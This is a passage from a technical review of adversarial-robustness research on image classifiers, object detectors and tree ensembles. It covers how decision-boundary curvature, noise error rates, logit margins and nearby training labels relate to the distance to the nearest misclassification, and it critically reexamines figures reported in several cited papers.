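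The two papers differ mainly in how much noise they use. In high dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball is close to its surface, so a random draw from a ball of radius δ behaves much like Gaussian noise with σ = δ/√n. Ford and colleagues' formula then gives a flip probability of about Φ(−√n · ε/δ). The noise in Ford and colleagues' example is about 24 times as long as the distance to the error, whereas Sutton and colleagues stopped at ten times. The table shows how much the noise size matters on CIFAR-10 if the boundary is a plane at exactly the attack distance.

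| Radius of the ball, as a multiple of ε | Highest possible chance of a flip per draw | Highest expected number of flips in 2,000 draws | Attackable images with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 6 × 10⁻²⁵ | 2.6% |
| 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0002 | 41% |
| 24 | 3% | 70 | not tested |

When the noise is 24 times longer than the distance to the error, the bound is a little loose, and the actual probability is about 1%, as in the example from Ford and colleagues. Both papers therefore describe the same geometry. If the noise is only a few times longer than that distance, finding no errors in a sample is almost no evidence of safety. With longer noise, errors are common enough to count, and the formula converts the count into a distance.

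Sutton and colleagues warn that the number of random draws needed to detect an error may grow exponentially with the dimension n. This is true if the total length of the noise stays fixed as n grows. If the noise per pixel stays fixed, the total length grows with √n and the chance that a draw flips the prediction stays the same. Their own theory includes a similar case, where there is no gap between the two classes. Typical inputs then move closer to the boundary as n grows, and random draws continue to flip the prediction.

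### Too many flips for a plane

The last column of the table conflicts with the flat-boundary model. If the boundary were a plane at the attack distance, the chance that any of the 2,000 draws at ten times that distance would flip a given image would be at most 0.02%, yet 41% of images flipped. The mismatch is far larger for ImageNet, because its images have 150,528 pixel values, which puts the bound at around 10⁻³²⁹ per draw.

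The attack may explain much of this. Sutton and colleagues computed the gradient once, at the original image, and tried 256 step lengths between 0 and 5 in that direction. As they acknowledge, the true distance may be shorter, and PGD, which takes repeated steps, would often find a closer adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, if the true distance were about 0.6 times the recorded one for every image, a flat decision boundary would produce roughly the 41% they observed. For the few ImageNet images that flipped, the attack would have to overstate the distance about elevenfold, which is possible for images very close to the boundary because the shortest step it tried was about 0.02.

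Sutton and colleagues give enough detail about two CIFAR-10 images to apply the formula of Ford and colleagues. For a picture of a cat, the attack needed a change of length 1.94 to flip the model's prediction. Of 2,000 random changes of length 19.41, 83 (4.15%) also flipped it. That length corresponds to σ = 0.35, so the formula puts the nearest error at 0.61, less than a third of the attack's distance. For an aeroplane, the attack needed a change of length 0.39, and 4 of 2,000 random changes of length 3.92 flipped the prediction. The formula gives 0.20, about half the attack's distance. If the boundary is roughly flat, counting errors under noise gave a better estimate of the distance to the nearest error than this attack did. A stronger attack on the same two images would show whether errors are that close, but Sutton and colleagues did not run one.

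The weakness of the attack also makes it harder to resolve a disagreement about training with noise. Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images increased both the amount of noise a network could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error, although adversarial training increased the distance more. Sutton and colleagues found that noise during training barely reduced the share of images that could be attacked successfully, and that strong noise greatly reduced accuracy. For the network that separates aeroplanes from automobiles, the strongest noise lowered test accuracy from 96% to 84% and the attack's success rate on correctly classified images from 87% to 74%.

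After training with the mildest noise, the average attack length fell in all nine problems with reported averages. For horses and ships, it fell from 1.41 to 0.60. The training may have brought the boundary closer, or it may have made the gradient a better guide to a boundary that was already close. An attack along a single gradient direction cannot distinguish these explanations.

### How flat are real boundaries?

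Slight curvature could also explain the extra flips. Suppose the boundary curls around the image like the inside of a sphere of radius R. At a distance s to the side, it is closer than a plane would be by about s²/2R. Noisy CIFAR-10 copies with σ = 0.1 are 5.54 to the side, so even with R = 150 the boundary there is 0.1 closer. For an image whose nearest error is 0.23 away, this raises the noise error rate from 1% to almost 10%, and the formula then gives a distance of 0.13. If the boundary bends away from the image by the same amount, the rate falls to about 0.04% and the formula gives 0.33.

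A real boundary can curve towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, and these effects partly cancel. The formula depends on its average curvature over all directions. For the cat, an average curvature with a radius of about 140 would explain the flips as well as a weak attack would.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how real boundaries bend. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same networks. For each image, they proceeded as follows:

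1. Search for the shortest change that flips the prediction.
2. Search for the shortest such change at right angles to the first.
3. Continue, each time at right angles to all the earlier changes, until there are 50.
4. Pick 100 random directions within the space that these changes span, and find the distance to the boundary along each.

The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. The table shows the accuracy of their smaller network, a ResNet-50, when an attacker can move each image by a given Euclidean length, but only along the first or the tenth direction found.

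| Training | Length of the change | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy, first direction | Accuracy, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 95% | 51% | 84% |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 95% | 2% | 10% |
| Adversarial | 0.25 | 91% | 80% | 91% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 91% | 36% | 74% |

For the ordinary network, an attacker who had to avoid the nine best directions could still flip most images with a change of 0.25. This contradicts Sutton and colleagues' suggestion that the boundary comes close in only "one or a few specific adversarial directions". But 50 directions are less than 2% of the 3,072, so the boundary can be close in dozens of directions and still be far away in almost all the rest.

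These results also show that the boundaries between an image's class and its rivals aren't all flat. A ten-class problem has nine such boundaries. If all nine were flat, an exact search would find at most nine directions, because every remaining direction would be parallel to all of them. The search by Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every image. Their search was inexact and had to keep pixel values within their allowed range, so some later directions may be left over from earlier ones, but that seems unlikely to explain all 41 extra directions.

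Paiton and colleagues then measured curvature directly, at boundary points near 50 of the images. They replaced the networks' usual activation function with a smooth one because curvature depends on second derivatives. At every point, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. On average, the boundaries of ordinary networks curved away from the image. Curvature was much stronger in the directions the attack had found than in random ones.

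This helps explain why the flat-boundary formula works as well as it does. Noise moves an image mostly in directions where the boundary is nearly flat, while an attack uses the directions where it curves most. Because the boundary bends away from the image on average, noise should cause fewer errors than it would with a flat boundary at the same distance, so the formula should tend to overestimate the distance. The panda's poodle error was closer than predicted, but the errors for both CIFAR-10 examples were slightly farther away than predicted. This kind of curvature doesn't explain the unexpected flips that Sutton and colleagues saw, because it would make flips rarer. The weak attack is therefore the likelier explanation, although they used different networks and much longer noise vectors.

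Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. Ford and colleagues nevertheless found that the formula fitted their adversarially trained network worst, although a flatter boundary should make it fit better. The two results may be compatible. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at boundary points close to the image, whereas noisy copies lie many times farther out. An adversarially trained network also tolerates more noise, so reaching a 1% error rate takes a larger σ, and the effect of any remaining curvature grows with the square of σ. With a radius of curvature of 150, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the shift in the boundary from 0.1 to 0.4. The two networks were also trained differently, one against ℓ∞ changes and the other against Euclidean ones. Neither paper reports both curvature and noise error rates for the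 same network, so this explanation remains untested.

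## Can vulnerable inputs be picked out without attacking them?

Many uses of a robustness estimate require only a ranking of inputs by vulnerability. For example, a hospital with enough staff to review 5% of a classifier's decisions needs to find the 5% of images whose classification would change under the smallest perturbations.

This order depends little on which attack is used. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) tested three ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They used a simple one-step attack to measure the smallest change to each image that alters a network's prediction, then repeated the measurement with five other attacks, including PGD. The rank correlation between the one-step attack and each of the others was between 0.82 and 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order.

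### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues rank inputs by the logit margin, which costs almost nothing because the model computes its scores anyway. They call a model margin-consistent if, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) exactly when d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂),

where d_in is the input margin and d_out is the logit margin. In other words, the two margins put all inputs in the same order.

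They prove that this is exactly the property needed to detect vulnerable inputs. If a model is margin-consistent, then for every ε there is a cut-off λ such that the vulnerable inputs, those with a violation within ε, are precisely the inputs with a logit margin of at most λ. This λ is the logit margin of the vulnerable input with the largest input margin. All other vulnerable inputs are at least as close to the boundary, so their logit margins are no larger than λ, while robust inputs are farther away and so have logit margins above λ.

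The converse also holds, because a single pair of inputs in the wrong order makes perfect detection impossible at some ε. Suppose input A has an input margin of 0.01 and a logit margin of 5, while input B has an input margin of 0.03 and a logit margin of 2. At ε = 0.02 only A is vulnerable, but any logit-margin cut-off high enough to flag A also flags B.

A Lipschitz constant does not guarantee that logit margins rank inputs in the same order as their distances from the boundary. If the logit margin can change by at most 10 points per unit of distance, an input 0.1 from the boundary can have a logit margin of up to 1, and an input 0.2 away can have one of up to 2. Their logit margins could therefore be 0.9 and 0.5, which would give the input closer to the boundary the larger logit margin.

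Ngnawé and colleagues suggest a different reason why the property might hold. A network's last layer computes the logits as a linear function of internal features, so the decision boundaries are planes in the space of those features. The logit margin is roughly proportional to the distance from the nearest plane. If the earlier layers stretch distances by about the same factor everywhere, the logit margin will also rank inputs by their distance from the boundary in the input space. In the models they checked, the distance between an image and its adversarial example correlated strongly with the distance between their features.

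### Tests on adversarially trained models

They tested 19 adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, most of them from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. To estimate input margins, they ran FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction, on all 10,000 test images. They checked these estimates by comparing the share of images that were correctly classified with an estimated margin above 8/255 to the models' accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

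Kendall's τ measures how well the two rankings agree. It is the share of image pairs that both margins rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For 30 of the 32 models, τ was between 0.68 and about 0.85, so the margins agreed on roughly 84% to 93% of pairs. The exceptions were two CIFAR-10 models labelled DI0 and XU80.

The table shows how well the logit margin detected vulnerable images at ε = 8/255. The detection score (AUROC) is the chance that a random vulnerable image has a lower logit margin than a random robust one, so guessing would score 50%. The last column shows how many robust images a user would wrongly flag with a cut-off that catches 95% of the vulnerable ones.

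| Models | Score used | Kendall's τ | Detection score | Robust images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 CIFAR-10 models | Logit margin | 0.68–0.82 | 93–98% | 13–33% |
| 13 CIFAR-100 models | Logit margin | 0.74–0.85 | 94–98% | 12–30% |
| DI0 | Logit margin | 0.28 | 67% | 83% |
| DI0 | Learned substitute | 0.57 | 88% | 51% |
| XU80 | Logit margin | 0.43 | 83% | 83% |
| XU80 | Learned substitute | 0.62 | 94% | 33% |

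Results were similar for ten CIFAR-10 models trained to resist Euclidean changes, with detection scores of 96% to 99%. For five ImageNet models at ε = 4/255, the scores were 91% to 96%. Even on the better models, the logit margin produces a fair number of false alarms, so it is more useful for deciding which images to attack or verify first than for replacing those checks. It also doesn't show whether a prediction is correct, since an input close to the boundary may be on either side of it.

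A lack of robustness doesn't explain the two failures, since XU80 was the third most robust of the 19 CIFAR-10 models. The last layer doesn't explain them either, because replacing the logit margin with the exact distance in feature space raised τ only from 0.28 to 0.32 for DI0 and from 0.43 to 0.45 for XU80. That leaves the earlier layers, which may stretch distances more around some images than around others. Both models were trained with methods designed to enlarge input margins directly, which may contribute to the failures. But a model trained with DI0's method against Euclidean changes had a τ of 0.66, so the method alone doesn't explain DI0's failure.

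For these two models, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict the input margin from the features. They used 5,000 training images whose margins they had estimated by attack, holding back 1,000 of them for validation. The network's predictions ranked images much better than the logit margin did, though not as well as the logit margin does in the other models. A user has to run attacks to train the network, but not to score new images.

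A user can't know in advance whether a new model will behave like DI0, so they must attack some inputs to check the ranking, though a few hundred may be enough. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random test images, used them to choose a cut-off, and then estimated each model's robust accuracy on all 10,000 images from the logit margins alone. The estimates were close to the published figures for the margin-consistent models but poor for DI0 and XU80.

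None of this helps much with an ordinarily trained classifier, because practically every image is vulnerable at 8/255. Some images still have larger margins than others, but whether the prediction flips at 0.3/255 or 0.6/255 makes no difference to an attacker who can use 8/255.

### Attackers who know the score

Someone ranking their own unaltered images can rely on the logit margin as far as the tests support it. Using it to screen incoming images is riskier, because an attacker may have altered them to have a high margin.

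If a model were perfectly margin-consistent, an attacker couldn't change an image's predicted class with a change of up to ε and also keep the logit margin above the cut-off. The altered image would lie within ε of the original, which has a different predicted class, so its input margin would be at most ε and its logit margin would have to be below the cut-off. But Ngnawé and colleagues measured how well logit margins rank images by input margin on ordinary test images, and an attacker can search for images where the ranking fails.

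Ngnawé and colleagues found that the altered images FAB produced nearly always had logit margins below the cut-off. These images are easy to detect because FAB searches for the nearest point on the boundary, where the top two scores are almost equal. An attacker who knew about the screening would go past the boundary and search the ε-ball for the wrong answer with the largest logit margin. They did not test such an attack.

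In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) found that even ordinary PGD can mislead a confidence score. They tried to separate clean images from images attacked at 2/255 using the probability the model gave to its predicted class. The detection score was 37%, worse than guessing, because the attacked images tended to get higher confidence than the clean ones. Checking whether the prediction survived six mild changes, such as a slight rotation or some blur, raised the score to 83%. An attacker who also optimised for stability under those changes could evade this check, but succeeded much less often in changing the prediction. Ngnawé and colleagues tested different networks, and adversarial training may make such confident errors harder to produce.

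### Adding slope and curvature

The logit margin does not measure how quickly the scores change around each input. Xu and colleagues include this rate of change in a score called Quad-CLEVER, which they designed to predict how much effort an attack will need. They studied attacks that hide a person from an object detector, a model that finds and labels objects in a picture.

For each person the detector has found, let g be the logarithm of the detector's confidence minus the logarithm of the threshold for reporting a detection. The person disappears when g falls to zero. Quad-CLEVER computes the slope b in the direction where g falls fastest, and the curvature κ along that direction. After moving a distance r, g is then approximately

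g − b·r + ½κ·r².

Setting this to zero and solving for r gives the score, r = 2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg)). With g = 1 and b = 2, a straight line would reach zero at 0.5. A κ of 1.5 flattens the descent and raises the distance to 0.67, while a κ of −2.5 steepens it and lowers the distance to 0.4. If κ is above 2, the curve never reaches zero, so the formula has no solution. An image with several people gets the smallest of their scores, since the attack succeeds as soon as one person disappears.

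The original CLEVER score used 512,000 gradients per input. Quad-CLEVER needs one gradient and one similar calculation for the curvature. However, it only uses information from the image itself, so it would miss anything unusual farther away.

Xu and colleagues tested Quad-CLEVER on YOLOv8s, a widely used detector, using driving scenes from BDD100K and harder pictures of pedestrians from EventPed, including night scenes and partly hidden people. They ran each attack for up to 500 steps and recorded the step at which it first succeeded. For PGD, the rank correlation between Quad-CLEVER and the number of steps was 0.975 on BDD100K and 0.922 on EventPed. For TOG, an attack designed for object detectors, it was 0.607 on BDD100K and 0.701 on EventPed. On BDD100K, 85% of the images in the hardest fifth to attack according to Quad-CLEVER were also in the hardest fifth for PGD, compared with 20%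 expected by chance.

The very high correlation for PGD is partly expected, because PGD used a fixed step size of 0.005. The number of steps therefore roughly measures the distance to the boundary, which the formula estimates. The TOG results are a better test of whether the score predicts attack effort more generally. Xu and colleagues don't compare Quad-CLEVER with the simpler ratio g/b or with the detector's confidence, so it is unclear how much including curvature improves the prediction.

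They then used the score to give more attack steps to the harder images. The table shows the change in the attack's success rate, in percentage points, compared with two other ways of using about the same number of steps.

| Dataset | Attack | Compared with shuffling the same budgets among images | Compared with equal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | PGD | +5.78 | +3.45 |
| BDD100K | TOG | +5.00 | +2.52 |
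| EventPed | PGD | +1.69 | −0.41 |
| EventPed | TOG | +0.07 | +2.67 |

The score ranked images well on EventPed but hardly helped to allocate effort. The study covers only one detector, and computing the score requires full access to that detector.

### Ranking inputs without the target model

An outsider may have to predict which inputs are vulnerable without access to the model. Raina and Gales trained small networks on the internal features of three known image classifiers to recognise attackable images, then tested the networks' average prediction on a fourth classifier they had not been trained on. They called an image attackable if PGD could change its predicted class with a perturbation smaller than 0.03, and robust if this took more than 0.10. The results below are for images that met the relevant definition on all four classifiers. The F1 score combines the share of flagged images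 that were flagged correctly with the share of relevant images that were found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Dataset | F1 using the fourth classifier's own confidence | F1 using the learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find attackable images | CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Find attackable images | CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Find robust images | CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| Find robust images | CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.233 |

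The high F1 scores for attackable images may simply reflect how common such images are. If 70% of images are attackable, flagging every image gives an F1 of 0.82. With ordinarily trained classifiers like these, robust images are harder to identify, and confidence was almost useless for finding them. The learned detector did better, though still poorly.

In *OTI*, Liang, Liu and Pun (2026) rank images without using a classifier. Their score adds up the strength of the edges and texture inside the main object, so an image with a small or faint object gets a low score and counts as easy to attack. They ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and attacked them with changes designed on one network and applied to others. Attacks on the 10% of images ranked most vulnerable succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than attacks on random images. Against adversarially trained models, the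 difference was about 12 points. These figures come from a single run.

Some of that difference may be unrelated to attacks. Liang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the classifier's answer is wrong afterwards, even if it was already wrong before. They note that images with small, faint objects are harder to classify even without an attack. Ranking images by that difficulty alone would therefore also show a gain.

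Developers can use such rankings to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. Raina and Gales found that attacking only the 40% of images their detector ranked most attackable gave competitive gains in robustness. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes earlier work that selects images by logit margin, and proposes selecting them by how stable the model is around each image instead.

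### How much of the neighbourhood flips

Two inputs can be equally far from the nearest flip and still differ greatly in the share of their neighbours that flip. In an example with two features and a neighbourhood of radius 1, the boundary near input A is a straight line at distance 0.5, and about 20% of the neighbourhood lies beyond it. The boundary around input B is a circle of radius 0.5 centred on the input, and 75% of the neighbourhood lies outside it. Both inputs have an input margin of 0.5. With 3,072 features instead of two, the share of flipped neighbours would be practically 0% for A and 100% for B.

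Average-case robustness measures this difference. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, define it as the probability that the prediction stays the same when Gaussian noise of a given strength σ is added to the input. They consider it more suitable for understanding and debugging a model than for security, since an attacker needs only one perturbation that changes the prediction. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies a similar idea to medical images.

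The direct way to measure this probability is to classify many noisy copies, and Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 per image for a stable result. Their faster estimator treats the boundary with each rival class as a plane:

1. For each rival, compute the predicted class's lead and the gradient of that lead.
2. Divide the lead by the length of the gradient to get the distance to that rival's plane, then divide by σ.
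3. Compute the probability that the noise crosses none of the planes.

With one rival class, the last step applies the noise-to-distance formula in reverse. With several, adding up the probabilities would double-count noisy copies that cross more than one plane. Suppose the noise crosses each of two planes 10% of the time. If the planes coincide, 10% of copies flip. If they are at right angles, 19% do, and if they lie on opposite sides of the input, 20% do. The estimator therefore uses a joint normal distribution that accounts for the angles between the planes. This distribution has one dimension per rival class, which for CIFAR-10 means 9 dimensions, compared with 3,072 for the input.

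A more accurate version averages the leads and gradients over a few noisy copies before fitting the planes. This partly corrects for the boundary's average curvature, which can distort estimates based on a single plane. Five copies were enough. For 50 CIFAR-10 images, the direct method took about 20 minutes on a graphics processor, the single-gradient version took 2 seconds and the averaged version took 6 seconds. The paper's text reports speed-ups of 35 and 17 times, but these timings imply about 600 and 200 times. Both versions were most accurate for weak noise and for models trained to have small gradients.

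The model's confidence was a poor substitute, partly because it does not change with the strength of the noise. Han and colleagues also trained a small network to tell images with high average-case robustness from images with low robustness, and it was right for 92% of CIFAR-10 test images. The same network was right only 58% of the time when separating high-confidence images from low-confidence ones. They conclude that average-case robustness is better than confidence at identifying images vulnerable to noise. But this experiment measures how easily a network can recognise each property from the image, so the direct comparison with noisy predictions is stronger evidence.

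Images with low average-case robustness tended to have dull colours and an object that blended into the background, while those with high robustness had bright colours and strong contrast. This fits the pattern Liang and colleagues found for attacks. Robustness also varied by class, with frogs more robust than aeroplanes.

For mild changes, the logit margin can provide a guarantee. Kalita and Singh show that a change can flip the prediction only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the distance it moves the logits. They apply their six mild changes to a set of calibration images and record √2 times the largest movement for each image. With 999 images and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the cut-off for the logit margin is the 950th smallest of these values. A new image is certified if its margin is above the cut-off, and the chance that an image is certified and its prediction flips anyway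 is at most 5%.

The method needs no labels and no altered copies of the new image, and the failure rate stayed within the limit in all 84 runs. It requires the new images to come from the same source as the calibration images. It also covers only the kinds of change used in calibration, so an adversarial change can move the logits much farther than the cut-off allows.

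## When does the training data make a violation foreseeable?

The previous sections used only the model to predict a flip. Training points with different labels that lie close together are the other source of evidence. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that a classifier with no training errors must have a large Lipschitz constant near two such points. For example, suppose two points are 0.01 apart, and at each one the correct class's score is 1 higher than the other class's. The difference between the two scores then goes from 1 to -1 over a distance of 0.01, so its rate of change must reach at least 200 per unit of distance.

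### Sorting violations by nearby labels

Chandra and colleagues turned this idea into a rule for tree ensembles. For a test point x and a chosen ε, it works as follows:

1. Run a verifier to find out whether the prediction changes anywhere in the ε-ball around x. If it doesn't, there is no violation to sort.
2. Collect the training points that lie in the same ball.
3. If any two of them have different labels, the violation is anticipated.
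4. If there are at least two and they all share one label, the violation is unanticipated.
5. If there are fewer than two, the violation is inconclusive.

If the ball contains two training points with different labels and the model classifies both correctly, a violation around x is certain, because the model's prediction for at least one of them differs from its prediction for x.

How a violation is classified depends heavily on ε, even when the model and the flip stay the same. In the five-point example, the model switches at 0.6946. With ε = 0.15, the ball around a test point at 0.8 contains the switch but only one training point, 0.7, so the violation is inconclusive. With ε = 0.25, the ball also contains 1.0, which has the same label as 0.7, so the violation is unanticipated. With ε = 0.45, it also contains 0.4, which has the other label, so the violation is anticipated.

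Increasing ε can change a violation from unanticipated to anticipated, but not the reverse, because the larger ball still contains every training point that was in the smaller one. If the ball contains the whole dataset, every violation is anticipated.

For the first step, Chandra and colleagues used a verifier from *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box in the input space, bounded by the thresholds on the path to that leaf. The ensemble's output is the sum of one leaf value per tree. The verifier looks for a combination of leaves, one from each tree, whose boxes all overlap inside the ε-ball and whose values sum to an output for the other class. It only has to check the boxes in pairs, because boxes that overlap pairwise share a region.

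The number of combinations can still grow exponentially with the number of trees, so the verifier merges trees in small groups and can stop early with a bound. If it stops early, it may fail to rule out a flip that doesn't exist. Chen and colleagues tested this on nine ordinarily trained models. For each model, the distances they could guarantee averaged between 66% and 100% of the true distances. Chandra and colleagues do not report how far they ran the verifier, so some of their violations may be cases it left undecided.

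### The counts for ten models

Their main example is a model for ijcnn1, a benchmark with 22 numerical features and two classes. With ε = 0.004, they found 258 violations around 2,200 randomly chosen test points. Of these, 35 were anticipated, 137 unanticipated and 86 inconclusive. They conclude that treating every violation as an inconsistency would produce many false positives. But the effect is small for this model, since removing the 35 anticipated violations still leaves 223.

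They then applied the rule to ten models that Chen and colleagues had released, one ordinary and one robust for each of five datasets. Each split in the robust models' trees was chosen by how well it performs under the worst small change to the inputs. All features lie between 0 and 1.

| Model | ε | Test points sampled | Anticipated | Unanticipated | Inconclusive | Share anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
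| Breast cancer, robust | 0.278 | 800 | 190 | 10 | 0 | 95% |
| Breast cancer, ordinary | 0.067 | 800 | 104 | 16 | 0 | 87% |
| Diabetes, robust | 0.036 | 800 | 389 | 2 | 1 | 99% |
| Diabetes, ordinary | 0.004 | 800 | 349 | 2 | 1 | 99% |
| ijcnn1, robust | 0.004 | 2,200 | 35 | 137 | 86 | 14% |
| ijcnn1, ordinary | 0.004 | 2,200 | 133 | 217 | 46 | 34% |
| Webspam, robust | 0.004 | 7,600 | 0 | 333 | 128 | 0% |
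| Webspam, ordinary | 0.004 | 9,900 | 10 | 96 | 19 | 8% |
| "Binary", robust | 0.004 | 36,900 | 784 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| "Binary", ordinary | 0.004 | 35,700 | 2,341 | 11 | 0 | 99.5% |

From these counts, Chandra and colleagues conclude that checking for robustness violations would "grossly overstate the number of anomalies". The same table counts glitches, which are much rarer. Across all ten models, 80% of violations (4,335 of 5,440) are anticipated, which seems to support their conclusion, but the share falls to 53% without the two models named "binary", which have 3,136 of those violations.

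Chandra and colleagues drew 100 test points for every feature a model has, so the two "binary" models account for 72,600 of the 97,700 points. The samples also contain repeats, because the full diabetes and breast cancer datasets have only 768 and 683 patients, and the researchers drew 800 points for each model. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) address a related problem without sampling test points. They divide the whole input space into regions and count those where changing a chosen set of features can flip the class.

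The models differ too much for any average to describe them. Six have an anticipated share of at least 87%, and the other four have at most 34%. If every anticipated violation were harmless and every other violation were an anomaly, the raw count would be exactly right for the robust webspam model, 16% too high for the robust ijcnn1 model, and about 130 times too high for the robust diabetes model. So even if all the counts are correct, the claim of gross overstatement holds for only some of the models.

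The values of ε differ too, from 0.004 to 0.278, and Chandra and colleagues do not explain how they chose them. A larger ε makes the "anticipated" label more likely, so the 95% for the robust breast cancer model is not comparable with the 14% for the robust ijcnn1 model.

### Counts that are hard to reconcile with the data

A violation is anticipated at ε = 0.004 only if two training points with different labels both lie within 0.004 of the test point, and so within 0.008 of each other. The paper doesn't explain how this could happen for nearly every violation of the "binary" models.

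These models almost certainly distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. The "binary" models have 1,000 trees, and the only 1,000-tree models that Chen and colleagues describe do this task. Chandra and colleagues also list a feature numbered 601 for one of the binary models, which is consistent with 784-pixel images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the closest two MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart in ℓ∞ distance. That is about 90 times too far for both to fit in the same ball. They would be no closer in Euclidean distance, which is never smaller than ℓ∞ distance.

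Distances between images would shrink if Chandra and colleagues compared only the pixels that the trees use, about 360 of the 784. But the ordinary model classifies 99.8% of test digits correctly using only those pixels, so 2s and 6s can rarely be nearly identical on them.

The diabetes counts are also surprising. At ε = 0.004, 349 of the 800 sampled points have a violation labelled as anticipated. Each would require two training patients with opposite diagnoses who both match the sampled patient on all eight features, to within 0.4% of each feature's range. Chen and colleagues list only 614 training patients. If those patients were spread evenly over the input space, the expected number this close to a sampled point would be about 10⁻¹⁴. Real data form clusters, which makes close neighbours far more common, but the gap between 10⁻¹⁴ and the required two is very large. The two diagnoses do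 overlap, since the models are right for fewer than 80% of test patients. This makes opposite labels more likely among close neighbours, but it doesn't explain why such close neighbours exist.

The webspam counts, by contrast, seem too low. Chen and colleagues computed the exact distance to the nearest flip for 500 test points under the ordinary webspam model, and the average was 0.00076. At least 81% of those points must have a flip within 0.004, because otherwise the average would be higher. The same rate among 9,900 sampled points would give about 8,000 violations, but Chandra and colleagues report 125.

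The two papers may have scaled the data differently, or Chandra and colleagues may have measured closeness in a way they don't describe. Until someone reruns the experiment, the table is weak evidence for how common anticipated violations are. Leaving out the diabetes models as well as the "binary" ones lowers the pooled share from 53% to 30%.

### What the labels leave open

The rule uses the model only to establish that a violation exists. It doesn't check where the prediction flips or whether the model fits the nearby training points. Suppose the left side of the ball around x contains a true class boundary, with correctly labelled points on both sides of it. On the right side of the ball, the model misclassifies a small region, and nothing in the data supports those predictions. Under the rule, the violation counts as anticipated because of the labels on the left, and the misclassified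 region on the right goes undetected.

An unanticipated violation may also be correct behaviour. In the admissions example, suppose the only training applicants within 0.05 of a grade of 8.49 had grades of 8.45 and 8.47, so both were labelled "reject". The model's switch at 8.5 is then unanticipated, because no nearby training applicant was accepted, but it follows the school's rule exactly.

Chandra and colleagues assume the training data are free of outliers. This matters because a single wrong label can turn every violation in a ball into an anticipated one. If 1% of labels are wrong at random and a ball contains 50 training points of one true class, the chance that at least one is mislabelled is about 39%. With 100 points, it is 63%. More data therefore makes the rule less reliable in this respect, unless someone cleans the labels first.

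Even standard datasets contain such errors. In SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, Yang and colleagues found one image that appears twice, labelled 1 in one copy and 5 in the other. In a subset of ImageNet they found three duplicated images, each with one copy labelled "cat" and the other "dog". For a test image close to one of these pairs, the rule would correctly attribute any flip to the data. The appropriate response would still be to correct the label rather than accept the model's behaviour.

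### Image datasets and empty balls

For ordinary image classifiers, the rule almost never finds an anticipated violation. Yang and colleagues searched four image datasets for the closest training images with different labels. Two images can fit in the same ℓ∞ ball only if its radius is at least half the distance between them. The table compares this minimum radius with the ε usually used in experiments.

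| Dataset | Usual ε | Closest training images with different labels | Smallest ball that could contain both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (9 classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The last two rows exclude the duplicates and a few very noisy images. The usual ε for CIFAR-10 is 0.031, or about 8/255. No ball of that radius contains two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels, whatever image it is centred on, so no violation counts as anticipated under the rule.

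The rule could hardly classify any violation as unanticipated either. Yang and colleagues repeated their search after giving the images random labels. With ten classes, about nine in ten pairs then have different labels, so the closest pair with different labels is usually about as close as the closest pair overall. No CIFAR-10 test image had a differently labelled training image within 0.098, which is three times the usual ε of 8/255. Almost every ball of radius ε around a test image therefore contains no training images, and the rule returns "inconclusive".

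Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary network that correctly classified 93.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, but none after a PGD attack with perturbations of at most 0.031. The attack therefore produced more than 9,000 violations around correctly classified images, and the rule would give no useful information about any of them.

The same distances do support a conclusion the rule misses, that the labels don't force any of these flips. Yang and colleagues prove this with a classifier that assigns each input to the class of the nearest example. If examples of different classes are always at least 0.212 apart, each example is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from every other. Moving it by less than 0.106 changes each of these distances by less than 0.106, so its own class is still the nearest. The classifier is therefore correct on every example and has no violation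 within any radius below 0.106.

The proof requires knowing where all the examples of each class lie, which a developer doesn't know for future images. Yang and colleagues showed that a neural network can also achieve such a result if it trains on the test images, reaching 99.99% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network that hadn't seen the test images correctly classified about 93% of the training images under attack but only 44% of the test images, so its resistance to attacks did not carry over well to new images.

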